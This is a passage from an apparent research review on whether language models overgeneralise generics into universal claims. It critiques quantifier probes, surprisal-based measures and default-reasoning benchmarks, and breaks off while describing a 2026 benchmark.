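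P = 1 − C(n − 2, 5) / C(n, 5)

Here C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five items from n. With ten quantifiers, P = 1 − 56/252, or about 78 percent. A model whose answers did not depend on the sentence could therefore appear to overgeneralise on most of the dataset.

Models could avoid quantifiers by offering other kinds of words, and some did so more than others. The table shows how many different modifiers each model produced and how its rate of universal quantifiers changed when the prompt also stated an exception.

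| Model | Different modifiers | Of more than one word | Rate when an exception was stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,633 | not reported | fell |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,351 | 617 | rose |
| GPT-4 | 4,077 | 1,505 | fell substantially |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,589 | 629 | rose |

GPT-4 produced 146 combinations of "only" and an adjective, such as "only female" and "only fertile", while GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 produced fewer than 50. Allaway and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the differences between the models. A model that writes "only female ducks lay eggs" accounts for the exception without using an ordinary quantifier.

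That is plausible, and the rates fell only in the two models with the larger vocabularies. But each "only female" also takes up one of the five places, which leaves less room for "all", much as new adjectives pushed the quantifiers down BERT's rankings. GPT-4's additions at least make true sentences, unlike BERT's "mountain".

Asking for the best quantifier also assumes that a generic has one. *Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari, Allaway and colleagues, 2026) compares thousands of naturally occurring generics with quantified sentences and argues that generics do not express quantities. If this is right, a model asked to add a quantifier to "birds can fly" has to turn the sentence into a different claim. Its choice of "all" might then be a loose paraphrase, as it sometimes is for people.

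A better test would establish beforehand which quantifier suits each sentence. *Quantifying Generalizations* (Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi, 2024) presents a dataset that pairs 1,837 sentences with the quantifier people would prefer, from "all" for "whales are mammals" to "no" for "unicycles clean dishes". "All" then counts as an error only where it is wrong, and a model that always answers "some" is marked wrong wherever people would prefer another quantifier. Collacciani and colleagues tested models including the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that the models were not very sensitive to quantifiers.

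### Stating an exception in the prompt

In the second version of the main probe, the prompt read "Birds can fly. However, penguins cannot fly. Therefore, [blank] birds can fly." The model again had to give five quantifiers. Allaway and colleagues tried up to three exceptions for each generic and averaged the results. The error increased in GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2, which is surprising because having the exceptions fresh in mind roughly halved the error among people.

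When GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama 2 gave a universal quantifier after one exception to a generic, it also gave one after all the other exceptions to that generic in 60 percent of cases. For GPT-3 and GPT-4, the figure was 24 percent. A few badly written exceptions therefore do not fully explain these results. In the models whose rates rose, universals also tended to rank higher in the list, so the rise did not come only from "all" appearing more often in fifth place.

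Allaway and colleagues suggest that some models had trouble relating several sentences to one another, but also note that the longer prompt may have affected the answers. The second possibility deserves more weight because the longer prompt states the generic before the question about it and adds "therefore", which presents the sentence with the gap as a conclusion. Either change could make a strong quantifier more likely, regardless of the exception.

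Two further results in the same study support this explanation. One comes from the masked language models BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, which were not tuned to follow instructions. Allaway and colleagues gave them the same sentences with a gap to fill, and measured how often "all" and "every" were among the five most likely words. Stating an exception raised this rate in all four models. They point out that the models could fill the gap with only one word, so "not all" was not a possible answer. Still, masked models of that period often failed to distinguish "can" from "cannot", so the repeated wording may well have affected them more than the fact about penguins did.

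The team also asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 direct questions about 1,000 of the generics, such as "Can all birds fly?", with or without "penguins cannot fly" in front. Here the exception reduced overgeneralisation in both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo could evidently take an exception into account when the question was simple, so the increase in its overgeneralisation in the main probe seems to be an effect of that probe's prompt.

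Llama 2's rate rose again, but its answers made little sense. It answered yes to only 10 percent of the plain generics, such as "Can birds fly?", and to 40 percent of the versions with "some". GPT-3.5-Turbo answered yes to 62 and 83 percent respectively, and GPT-4 to 72 and 91 percent. Because Llama 2 rejected most true statements of the form "some birds can fly", it has a more basic problem with the task than overgeneralisation.

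To isolate the effect of an exception, the probe would have needed a control prompt that replaced it with a harmless sentence, such as "sparrows can fly". Leidinger, Van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, made a similar comparison by showing chat models either exceptions or supporting examples. Llama 2 and Mixtral, among others, accepted "Stimulants can be used to treat ADHD" on its own but rejected it after seeing examples, even supporting ones. So an added sentence can change a model's answer even when it gives no reason to reject the claim.

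### Separate yes-or-no questions

Allaway and colleagues' supplementary probe, which used the same 1,000 generics, is closer to the experiments on people, and its results are easier to interpret. In separate prompts, the model had to answer yes or no to the universal ("All birds can fly"), the version with "some", the plain generic, and an exception ("Penguins cannot fly"). Because the prompts were separate, the exception could not influence the answer about the universal. The probe does not include GPT-3 because OpenAI had withdrawn that model.

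The answers about the universal and the exception combine in four ways. The table's figures of 25 percent for overgeneralisation and 2 percent for the last row are calculated from the other figures, which Allaway and colleagues report.

| Universal | Exception | Interpretation | GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Correct | about 71% | 26% |
| Yes | Yes | Overgeneralisation | about 25% | very low |
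| Yes | No | Possibly ignorance of the exception | about 2% | not reported |
| No | No | Unclear | about 2% | 40% |

Possible ignorance accounts for about 7.5 percent of the universals that the GPT models accepted, or about 2 percent of all the generics. The models must therefore have accepted roughly 27 percent of the universals, and in about 25 of every 27 such cases they also accepted the exception.

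This is the best evidence in the study that chat models of 2023 overgeneralised. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 agreed to about a quarter of the universals while agreeing, in a separate conversation, to a statement that contradicts them. Lack of knowledge can explain very few of these cases. (For GPT-3.5-Turbo that is partly built in, since the same model had already approved the exceptions as true when the dataset was made.)

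The rate looks similar to the human one (23 or 48 percent among people who had the fact right, depending on the order of the tests), but this may be a coincidence. The human figures are for minority characteristic generics such as "ducks lay eggs", while the models' sentences included generics of every type and many exceptions about injured or captive animals. Allaway and colleagues do not separate the results by type of generic or exception, so it is unclear how often the models made the mistake about ducks.

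Llama 2's low rate is not a sign of good judgement either. It rejected both statements in 40 percent of cases, and another 19 percent of its responses were not recognisable as yes or no, including some blank lines. It accepted the universal in at most about 15 percent of cases.

A more serious weakness is that the right answer is "yes" for three of the four questions and "no" only for the universal. A model that always said "yes" would therefore score 100 percent for overgeneralisation, and a weaker tendency to agree would produce some of the same errors. The GPT models clearly did not always say "yes", but the probe has no plainly false sentences, such as "all birds have gills", that could reveal a weaker tendency.

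Chat models' answers may reflect a tendency to agree. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 28 models whether it follows deductively from "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" that Chuck is cute. The right answer is no, because Chuck might be an exception, but it would be yes if the first premise were "all cats are cute". On questions of this form, the models averaged 25 percent correct with the generic and 75 percent with the universal, so they said yes about three-quarters of the time in both cases. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that the models may be treating generics as universals or defaulting to "yes", but their data do not settle which.

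They also found that small changes in wording could greatly change the models' results. When they rephrased one of their reasoning problems in several ways, some versions made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.99), while for another the correlation was close to zero. Allaway and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts might change the size of their results, and say they aimed to find out whether models ever show the effect. The yes-or-no probe comes close to establishing that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 do, but it is too crude to rank the models or to measure the effect reliably in any of them.

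### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either probe on models released in 2025 or 2026. The latest models in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's tests are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and the tests concern inferences about individuals. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* uses a newer benchmark with questions about "all" and "some", but they are about situations described in text or shown in a picture. They test whether a model understands the quantifiers, not whether it accepts false universal claims about real ducks.

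*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes the most recent models tested on generics. Its twelve instruction-tuned models include the reasoning models Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. The models rated generics but were not asked to judge the matching universals. In one part of the study, six smaller models from 2024 and 2025 explained their reasoning before giving a rating. When they rejected a generic, they commonly objected that it overgeneralised, applying to more members of the kind than it should. Models of this size can therefore raise the objection unprompted, at least when they have room to explain. The 2023 models had no such room in the yes-or-no probe, so anyone repeating it would need to compare one-word answers with reasoned ones.

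## Measuring which quantifier a model finds most likely

A chat model's reply to a question about ducks depends on the question's wording and on the tuning that taught the model to answer. Researchers can avoid both influences by giving the model a plain sentence, such as "all ducks lay eggs", and measuring the probability it assigns to each word. This works on pre-trained models as well as chat models.

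Prompts can also hide what a model has learned. A model asked which of two sentences is better has to handle the question as well as the sentences, so it may answer wrongly even if it gives the better sentence a higher probability. Hu and Levy (2023) argue in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that researchers should measure probabilities directly. However, Abassy and colleagues found that models' written ratings of generics matched people's ratings better than a probability measure did.

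### From surprisal to a best-fitting quantifier

Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway, Haddow and Birch developed p-acceptability in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* to identify which quantifier makes the rest of a sentence easiest to predict. The researcher writes four versions of a generic, three beginning with "all", "most" or "some" and one with no quantifier, and measures the surprisal of the property (the words after the verb) in each.

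Likely words have low surprisal. If the property has n tokens (words or pieces of words), the measure takes their average surprisal:

H = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | all the text before tᵢ)

The quantifier in the version with the lowest H is the "p-acceptable" one. In "tigers have stripes", the property is the single word "stripes". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Opening | Probability of "stripes" | Surprisal in bits |
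|---|---|---|
| All tigers have | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| Tigers have | 0.27 | 1.89 |
| Most tigers have | 0.24 | 2.06 |
| Some tigers have | 0.10 | 3.32 |

"All" ranks first, but only by 0.15 bits. If the probability after "tigers have" rose from 0.27 to 0.31, the version with no quantifier would rank first instead. The measure records only which version ranks first, so a narrow lead counts the same as a large one.

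The win for "all" means that "stripes" is a likely word after "all tigers have", not that the model treats "all tigers have stripes" as true. The word could be likely because people who begin a sentence that way tend to go on to name a typical feature of tigers. "Some tigers have stripes" is true but odd, since "some" suggests that the others don't. A writer who begins "some tigers have" is more likely to continue with "white fur". The measure therefore reflects what people choose to say as well as what is true.

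It does remove one problem that affected the tests on BERT. The probability of a whole sentence is a product:

p(all tigers have stripes) = p(all tigers have) × p(stripes | all tigers have)

The first factor depends partly on how common the word "all" is. That frequency influenced BERT's rankings in the gap tests, but p-acceptability uses only the second factor.

### ConGen and the Mistral results

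Most collections of generics contain sentences that a researcher or a model made up, or sentences without their surrounding text. The Edinburgh team wanted to know how people use generics in practice, so they built ConGen, a set of 2,873 real sentences with their contexts. It has 970 generics, 571 sentences with "all", 736 with "most" and 596 with "some". One of the generics is "swimmers have long torsos", from a discussion of Michael Phelps.

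About three-quarters of the sentences come from Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models. A model that had memorised one of these sentences would give its ending the highest probability after the original opening, whatever the quantifier meant. To check for this, the team added Reddit comments from June and July 2024, which the models had not seen in training. The team used a classifier to find candidate sentences and labelled them by hand, with one person labelling most of them.

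The test used three Mistral models of different sizes, the smallest with 7 billion parameters. The first comparison included all four versions of each sentence. For every sentence type, the models rated the writer's original version most likely more often than any other. When the smallest model was wrong on a "some" sentence from ConGen, it usually rated "most" highest and rarely "all", which would be expected if it had partly learned how the quantities differ.

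However, the match was not close. Without context, the smallest model picked the bare version for only 34 percent of the sentences that were originally generic, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. With 128 tokens of the preceding text, the figure rose to 45 percent.

The split mentioned earlier, with "all" and "most" at about 40 percent each and "some" at about 18, comes from a second test. This test used only the generics and compared the three quantifiers without the bare version. Results were similar across the three models.

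"All" is sometimes the right quantifier, as in "beetles are insects", since every beetle is an insect. But the team thought the share of wins for "all" was high, and suggested that the models might be reproducing the generic overgeneralisation effect. They said that confirming this would take finer annotation, because ConGen does not record which of its generics have exceptions, and therefore where "all" is wrong.

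The team's published examples include errors in both directions. "All" was the most likely quantifier for "unicellular organisms have just one cell", where it is correct by definition, but also for "Weimaraners are canine athletes", which must have at least one exception. The most likely quantifier was too weak for "modern day birds descend from dinosaurs", where it was "some" although all of them do, and for "red blood cells transport oxygen", where it was "most".

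Those errors could also inflate the team's estimate that nearly one in five natural generics is weak, meaning that it holds for only a minority of the kind. (The share was 23 percent in the much larger GenericsKB.) The team counts a generic as weak if "some" fits it best, so the estimate is too high if sentences like the one about birds are common in that group.

Abassy and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using ConGen's generics and 84 sentences from research on people. In every model, "all" ranked first more often than any other option, including the bare version. It ranked first for 30 to 42 percent of the ConGen generics and 37 to 71 percent of the 84 sentences.

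The range for the 84 sentences is more informative because their types are known. Twelve are minority characteristic generics such as "ducks lay eggs", twelve describe properties that are merely common ("cars have radios"), and twelve are striking generics. Adding "all" would make nearly every one of these 36 sentences false, so "all" could be right for at most about 48 of the 84, or 57 percent. The model that reached 71 percent must therefore have rated "all" most likely in about a dozen sentences where it is false. For that model at least, this is firmer evidence that "all" is rated most likely too often than the 40 percent from ConGen.

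The measure does respond to how common a property is, even if it puts the boundary for "all" in the wrong place. In five of the six models, the sentences for which "all" was the most likely quantifier had the highest average prevalence, as estimated by people, and those for which "some" was most likely had the lowest.

### When whole sentences give a different answer

Collacciani and colleagues also measured surprisal, and found that the models they tested were largely insensitive to quantifiers. Of their 1,837 sentences, people would prefer "all" for 500, "most" for 217, "some" for 500, "few" for 120 and "no" for 500. The researchers put each of the five quantifiers in front of every sentence and averaged the surprisal of all the words, including the quantifier. If a model were sensitive to quantifiers, the preferred one should give the lowest average.

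The models tested were BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, all from 2018 to 2023. Most of them found "some", "most" and "all" less surprising than "few" and "no" in every group of sentences, whichever quantifier was right. In Llama 2, the five were roughly level. "Unicycles clean dishes" remained surprising even when adding "no" made it true. The models did best on sentences that called for "all", but only because they favoured that quantifier generally.

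The Edinburgh team used a Mistral model of the same size and reached a more favourable conclusion, partly because the teams measured different words. The surprisals in the next table, in bits, are again invented.

| Version | Quantifier | "postmen" | "carry" | "oil" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All postmen carry oil | 8 | 15 | 4 | 12 | 9.75 |
| Few postmen carry oil | 12 | 15 | 4 | 10 | 10.25 |
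| Postmen carry oil | none | 18 | 4 | 12 | 11.33 |

In this example, the property word "oil" has 2 bits less surprisal after "few" than after "all", as it should. But "few" is a rarer way to start a sentence and has 4 bits more surprisal than "all", so the sentence with "all" has the lower average surprisal.

The bare version does worst for a different reason. Its total surprisal is the lowest of the three, at 34 bits, but its first word is the noun, which is hard to predict and makes up a third of the average, whereas the noun makes up a quarter in the other versions. Averaging over the sentence therefore penalises generics for a reason unrelated to their meaning.

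When the Edinburgh team scored whole sentences in ConGen, the smallest Mistral model chose the bare version for 0.7 percent of the original generics, compared with 34 percent when they scored only the property. With 128 tokens of context, the gap narrowed, and the rates were 32 and 45 percent. This fits the explanation above, since a sentence's opening words are much easier to predict when the model is given the preceding text.

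Sentence length probably makes the problem worse. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025) point out in *MGEN* that the sentences in Collacciani's dataset average fewer than four words, so an added quantifier makes up a large part of each one. Natural generics are much longer, averaging nearly 17 words in MGen, a collection of about 4.1 million real generic and quantified sentences.

### Why "few" is harder than "most"

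The choice of words to measure cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the two teams also tested different quantifiers. ConGen contains no sentences with "few" or "no". A model can do reasonably well with "all", "most" and "some" by predicting typical properties and adjusting its confidence a little. With "few" and "no", it has to reverse its predictions. For example, "oil" is a better ending than "mail" for a sentence about what few postmen carry.

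Earlier studies had found that models struggle with quantifiers. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Rarely a problem?*, reported that predictions after quantifiers such as "few" got worse as models got larger. Like Collacciani and colleagues, they found the models much more sensitive to whether a statement was typical than to its quantifier.

Gupta (2023), in *Probing quantifier comprehension in large language models*, compared pairs of sentences. A model should find "most postmen carry mail" less surprising than "few postmen carry mail", and "few postmen carry oil" less surprising than "most postmen carry oil". Accuracy was about 50 percent. Collacciani and colleagues argue that this figure is misleading, because a model that always prefers "most" to "few" would get one of the two comparisons right, and so score 50 percent, without understanding either quantifier.

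According to the Edinburgh team, Gupta had measured only the critical words. If so, leaving the quantifier out of the sum is not enough to make a model look competent with "few". Neither team reports applying p-acceptability to Collacciani's sentences with all five quantifiers as candidates, which would be the obvious next step. MGen, which includes 8,085 sentences with "few" and 4,121 with "no", would also allow a test on natural text.

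Collacciani and colleagues suggest that people may share models' insensitivity to quantifiers. The N400, an electrical brain response, is stronger when people read an unexpected word. Urbach and Kutas (2010) found that replacing "most" with "few" changed how plausible people judged a sentence to be, but did not reverse the N400 in the same way. Surprisal also measures word-by-word prediction, so it may be closer to this immediate response than to a considered judgement.

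To get closer to a considered judgement, the team asked the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral to pick the most truthful of the five quantified sentences. Both models now strongly favoured "some". Llama 2 chose correctly for 75 percent of the sentences where "some" was correct and for none of those where "all" was correct. The corresponding figures for Mistral were 82 and 16 percent.

The question may explain why this result looks like the opposite of overgeneralisation. "Some whales are mammals" is strictly true, so a model asked for the most truthful sentence can always safely choose "some" when the property is real. When given the generic as a premise instead, as in "birds fly, therefore...", both models moved towards "most" and "all". Because the same models can look cautious or sweeping depending on the question, a measure that involves no question would be useful.

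Newer models can do better with "all" and "some" when they are given the facts. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* tested ten models that process both text and images, using questions such as whether all the blocks on a table are red when 12 of the 20 are red and 8 are blue. The paper compared the probabilities the models gave to "yes" and "no" instead of reading a written reply. At least two of the ten reliably passed both this test and a separate test of recognising objects in pictures.

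### If generics do not express quantities

Once the bare version is excluded, p-acceptability always assigns a generic one of "all", "most" or "some". The Edinburgh team called the selected quantifier the generic's implicit quantification, which suggests that a generic contains a hidden quantity and that the measure reveals it.

The same four researchers, with the philosopher Mahrad Almotahari, reject that idea in *Generics are not quantificational*, using language-model probabilities as evidence. The probabilities reproduce many known facts about what quantifiers mean, which is some reason to trust the method. They also show systematic differences between how generics and their quantified counterparts behave in text. If a generic were just a sentence with an unspoken quantifier, the two should behave alike. Abassy and colleagues summarise the paper as concluding that no single quantifier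 preserves a generic's meaning.

An earlier result from ConGen suggests the same. Adding about 20 tokens of preceding context made the largest Mistral model noticeably better at recovering the bare form of a generic, but helped much less with sentences that had explicit quantifiers. Passages from unrelated documents did not help. When the bare form was unavailable, the context barely changed how often the model found "all", "most" or "some" most likely. This means the context did not mainly provide information about how many members of the kind have the property.

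However, the inference from patterns in text to meaning can be challenged. Two expressions with the same meaning can appear in different contexts because one is more formal or more emphatic. Linguists who believe in the unspoken quantifier GEN can also reply that it was never supposed to match "all", "most" or "some". Many compare it to adverbs such as "generally", which were not among the candidates tested with p-acceptability. MGen has sentences with "generally", "typically", "usually" and "normally", so researchers can use it to test the comparison.

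If the 2026 argument is right, p-acceptability measures how well each quantified sentence fits the kind and the property. The most likely quantifier still tracks prevalence, but it would not be a translation of the generic. Finding that "all" is most likely would therefore not show that a model had read "tigers have stripes" as "all tigers have stripes". To show that, a researcher has to give the model the generic and see what it concludes about other tigers.

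## Tests of what models infer from a generalisation

Someone who knows that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird will probably conclude that Tweety flies. This is a mistake as a deductive inference, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are, because "birds fly" leaves room for birds that don't. It is a good default inference, since a default conclusion only has to be reasonable until an exception appears, but it should be withdrawn if Tweety turns out to be a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Defeasible Reasoning* describes such arguments as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid".

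Logicians express the difference as a property called monotonicity. If a set of premises Γ deductively entails a conclusion φ, then adding any further information Δ leaves the conclusion standing:

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ

Default inference breaks this rule, since adding "Tweety is a penguin" takes a conclusion away.

| Premises | Must Tweety fly? | Is it reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies? |
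|---|---|---|
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | No | Yes |
| All birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Yes | Yes |
| Birds fly. Penguins are birds that don't fly. Tweety is a penguin. | No | No |
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. Penguins don't fly. | No | Yes |

A model that answers "Tweety flies" in the top row has therefore overgeneralised only if the question was about what must be true. In the penguin row, the same answer is wrong by either standard. The bottom row includes an exception but gives no reason to think that Tweety is one, so the default conclusion should still hold.

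### Horns on an invented sheep

Allaway and colleagues tested the top and bottom rows with invented subtypes. They gave the model premises such as "Sheep have horns" and "A Yeb is a sheep", then asked whether "A Yeb has horns" logically follows. Because "Yeb" is made up, the model can't use facts about a real breed. Half the questions had the opposite conclusion, "A Yeb does not have horns", and half added an intermediate step, in which a Yeb is a bighorn sheep and bighorn sheep are sheep.

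The team wrote 4,000 such questions from 1,000 animal generics, then repeated them with an irrelevant exception added, such as the fact that sheep dehorned for safety have no horns. A model counted as endorsing inheritance if its answer was "yes" to the positive conclusion or "no" to the negative one. The table shows percentages without the exception to the left of each arrow and with it to the right.

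| Model | Endorsed inheritance, overall | "Yes" to "A Yeb has horns" | "Yes" to "A Yeb does not have horns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88.7 → 26.7 | 88.5 → 11.6 | 10.7 → 58.2 |
| GPT-3 | 95.6 → 35.9 | 94.4 → 16.4 | 3.2 → 44.7 |
| GPT-4 | 99.2 → 84.5 | 98.5 → 72.7 | 0.1 → 3.7 |

The overall score mixes right and wrong answers. It does not logically follow that a Yeb lacks horns, so "no" to the negative conclusion is correct, even though it counts as endorsing inheritance. The middle column contains the evidence of overgeneralisation. Before the exception, the models said at least 88 percent of the time that it logically follows that a Yeb has horns, which is true only if "sheep have horns" means that all sheep do. A habit of saying "yes" can't explain this, because they nearly always said "no" to the negative conclusion.

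The models may still have treated "logically follow" as meaning "is a sensible conclusion", in which case their answers were fine. Allaway and colleagues checked the wording on a small set of handwritten questions, but they used only one prompt and did not include a version that began "all sheep have horns".

By strict logic, the exception improved the answers in the middle column. GPT-3.5 now correctly rejected "A Yeb has horns" 88 percent of the time. But the last column shows that GPT-3.5 had not become more logical. In 58 percent of cases it said it logically follows that a Yeb has *no* horns, and GPT-3 did so in 45 percent, although the premises do not state that Yebs are dehorned. This answer is wrong by both standards. It is also a kind of overgeneralisation, since the models extended a fact about dehorned sheep to other sheep. GPT-4 rarely gave this answer.

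Allaway and colleagues partly defend the models, arguing that people usually mention things because they matter, so a listener who hears about Yebs and then about dehorned sheep may suspect a connection. Experiments by Elio and Pelletier found that the choice and number of exceptions also affect people's default conclusions. This explains why a model might hesitate about the horns, but it is a weaker justification for asserting that there are none.

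### Comparing "cats are cute" with "all cats are cute"

Kirkpatrick and Sterken did compare generics with "all" statements, in questions like the one about Chuck the cat. They also asked the same 28 models whether each conclusion follows from the generic by default. For the patterns below, the right answer is "no" when the question is whether the conclusion follows deductively from the generic, and "yes" for the other questions. The table shows how often the models said "yes", calculated from the accuracies in the study.

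| Pattern | Generic, by default | Generic, deductively | Universal, deductively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly, Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies | 80.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Adults have driving licences, Mary has none, so Mary isn't an adult | 80.3% | 65.5% | 69.3% |
| As in the top row, with the added fact that Tweety is a sparrow | 75.8% | 68.8% | 67.7% |
| As in the top row, with the added generic that whales swim | 73.0% | 69.9% | 65.4% |

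Neither "deductively" nor "all" made much difference. If the models had distinguished between the two standards, the middle column would be close to zero. As with Chuck, the models could be reading generics as universal statements, or they could tend to answer "yes".

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also calculated correlations across the models and patterns. Accuracy on the deductive version with a generic premise correlated negatively with accuracy on the default version (r = −0.647) and on the deductive version with a universal premise (r = −0.584). They interpret this as a systematic failure to draw the two distinctions. But the correct answer is "no" for the deductive version with a generic premise and "yes" for the other two, so differences in how readily models say "yes" would be enough to make both correlations negative.

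When the premises stated that the individual lacked the property, the models correctly refused to infer it 87 percent of the time in default reasoning and 90 percent in deductive reasoning. With a universal premise, the answer scored as correct is "yes", because "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" entail that Tweety flies even if another premise denies it. The models gave that answer only 7 percent of the time, which is understandable given the conflicting premises. Three more of the eight patterns mention an actual or possible exception, and the models scored only 30 to 38 percent on these with "all". Results on these four patterns reflect how models handle awkward premises more than how they understand generics.

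### When step-by-step reasoning hurts

Many of the same models were good at default reasoning itself. The full study covers 20 patterns from the literature on logic. One is the "penguin principle", in which a fact about penguins overrides one about birds. Another is the "Nixon diamond", in which Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both, so neither conclusion follows. On the 15 patterns that experts agree about, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 percent (guessing would give 50 percent). Code Llama 34B, a programming model, scored 6.5 percent.

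Kirkpatrick and Sterken then had the models reason step by step before answering. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75 percent with one-word answers, accuracy fell by an average of 11.14 percentage points (standard deviation 15.74). Llama 2 Chat 13B, Llama 2 Chat 70B and Yi Chat 34B fell by 33 to 42 points, and without those three the average fall is about 5.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, while the two versions of GPT-4o improved by 5 and 17 points.

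Choosing the models by their one-word scores probably exaggerated the fall, since it favours models that happened to do well with that prompt. The ten models below the cut-off gained about 9 points on average from reasoning.

The written steps are still informative. Kirkpatrick and Sterken examined the mistakes of three models and found that the models treated exceptions as counterexamples to a generic, required deductive certainty, or rejected a generic because it might not be true of enough cases. A model that writes "penguins don't fly, so this is false" gives clearer evidence of confusing a generic with a universal than one that answers "yes" to a question about Tweety.

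### Answers that shift for no good reason

Overreaction also affects judgements of the generic itself, as in the earlier example about stimulants and ADHD. In that study, Leidinger and colleagues tested seven open chat models, each only on generics it had already accepted, so agreement started at 100 percent and could only fall.

Agreement fell sharply on abstract generics such as "birds have property P". After an exception, four models rejected every abstract generic. After a supporting example, such as "eagles have property P", three models still accepted over 90 percent, but Mixtral accepted under 10 percent. After an unrelated sentence, agreement fell below 20 percent in five of the seven models. Only OpenHermes stayed above 85 percent after unrelated sentences on both abstract and everyday generics.

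Leidinger and colleagues describe the models' response to exceptions as similar to human reasoning. This is puzzling because, by their own account, people still accept "birds fly" when they hear about penguins, while a classical reasoner gives it up. General instability is a more likely explanation for the response than the models treating generics as universals, because many of the same models also stopped agreeing with a generic after supporting or unrelated sentences. Repeating the question may also have acted as a cue that the first answer was wrong, although the team got similar results with another prompt format.

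In *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, Allaway and McKeown (2025) instead tested how models judge the strength of a conclusion. Their format follows *Thinking like a skeptic*, by Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues. The model is given an inference and some new information, and has to judge whether the new information makes the conclusion more likely, less likely or neither. The dataset has 94,671 questions built from 8,726 generics about animals. In the examples below, the model is told that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox is a cat, and the conclusion it has to judge is that Wumoxes sleep in trees.

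| New information | Expected answer | Llama 3 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards are cats and sleep in trees | More likely | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| Leopards sleep in trees (and a Wumox is a leopard) | More likely | 99.9% | 13.1% |
| Koalas are not cats and sleep in trees | More likely | 93.6% | 0% |
| Cheetahs are cats and don't sleep in trees | Less likely | 94.2% | 77.5% |
| Cheetahs don't sleep in trees (and a Wumox is a cheetah) | Less likely | 100.0% | 97.3% |
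| Dogs are not cats and don't sleep in trees | No effect | 0.0% | 100% |
| Cats sleep in beds | No effect | 2.1% | 99.8% |

None of the twelve instruction-tuned models did well on every kind of question. The best F1 score, averaged equally over the three answers, was about 0.64 out of 1. Llama 3 almost never labelled irrelevant information as irrelevant, while GPT-4, whose figures come from a subset of 200 generics, labelled nearly everything irrelevant except bad news.

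Some of GPT-4's "errors" are defensible. Someone who already knows that cats sleep in trees learns little about Wumoxes from hearing that leopards do too, and even less from hearing that koalas do. Allaway and McKeown had people answer 390 of the questions, and the participants' answers matched the official ones 79 percent of the time. Most disagreements were over cases like the koala and the cheetah.

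The row where the Wumox is a cheetah has the same structure as the example of Tweety the penguin, and the models did much better on it. Eight of the twelve answered "less likely" at least 88 percent of the time. The wording may have helped, because most of the models tended to answer "less likely" when the new information contained "not".

### Inheritance after pre-training alone

Nearly all the models above are instruction-tuned. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, tested 22 models that were only pre-trained, among them BERT, GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. They compared the probability of the same ending after two different openings:

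log p(can fly | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug)

log p(can fly | A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug)

A model is correct if the robin version gives the higher value. A model that treated all birds as equally likely to fly would do no better than chance, so the test can detect a failure to account for exceptions. The models averaged 68.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

They did about as well (67.1 percent) on plain sentences about the same animals, such as "a robin can fly" and "a penguin can fly". Across the full set of plain sentences, the mistakes were concentrated in comparisons between similar things. Models easily identified a bear as likelier to breathe than a bottle, but accuracy dropped by as much as 25 points for pairs such as walrus and shark with the property "is a mammal". The models seem to have extended properties from one thing to similar ones, though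 they may also have lacked the relevant facts.

Misra and colleagues added a second invented animal to check whether the models were following the argument or only associating "robin" with "fly". Given "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a...", the model should assign "can fly" a higher probability after "wug" than after "dax". Average accuracy was 59.2 percent when the sentence about the dax came first and 47.2 percent when it came between the sentence about the wug and the conclusion, as in this example.

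Among models that read from left to right, the bigger ones did worse. GPT-J ended up 26.2 points below chance, even on items where it had the underlying fact right, so it usually attached the property to whichever animal it had read about last. That is a failure to keep track of the text, and should not count as overgeneralisation about birds. (GPT-3 models also scored below chance on a smaller version of this test.)

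### Newer models and the penguin problem

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine newer and older models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and several versions of Gemma 4. Each conversation revealed facts about invented things one at a time. After each fact, the model said whether a conclusion held or answered "unknown". A program worked out the right answer from the rules given so far.

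The main measure applies when a model has just answered "yes". It compares accuracy after a fact that supports the conclusion with accuracy after one that defeats it:

gap = accuracy after support − accuracy after defeat

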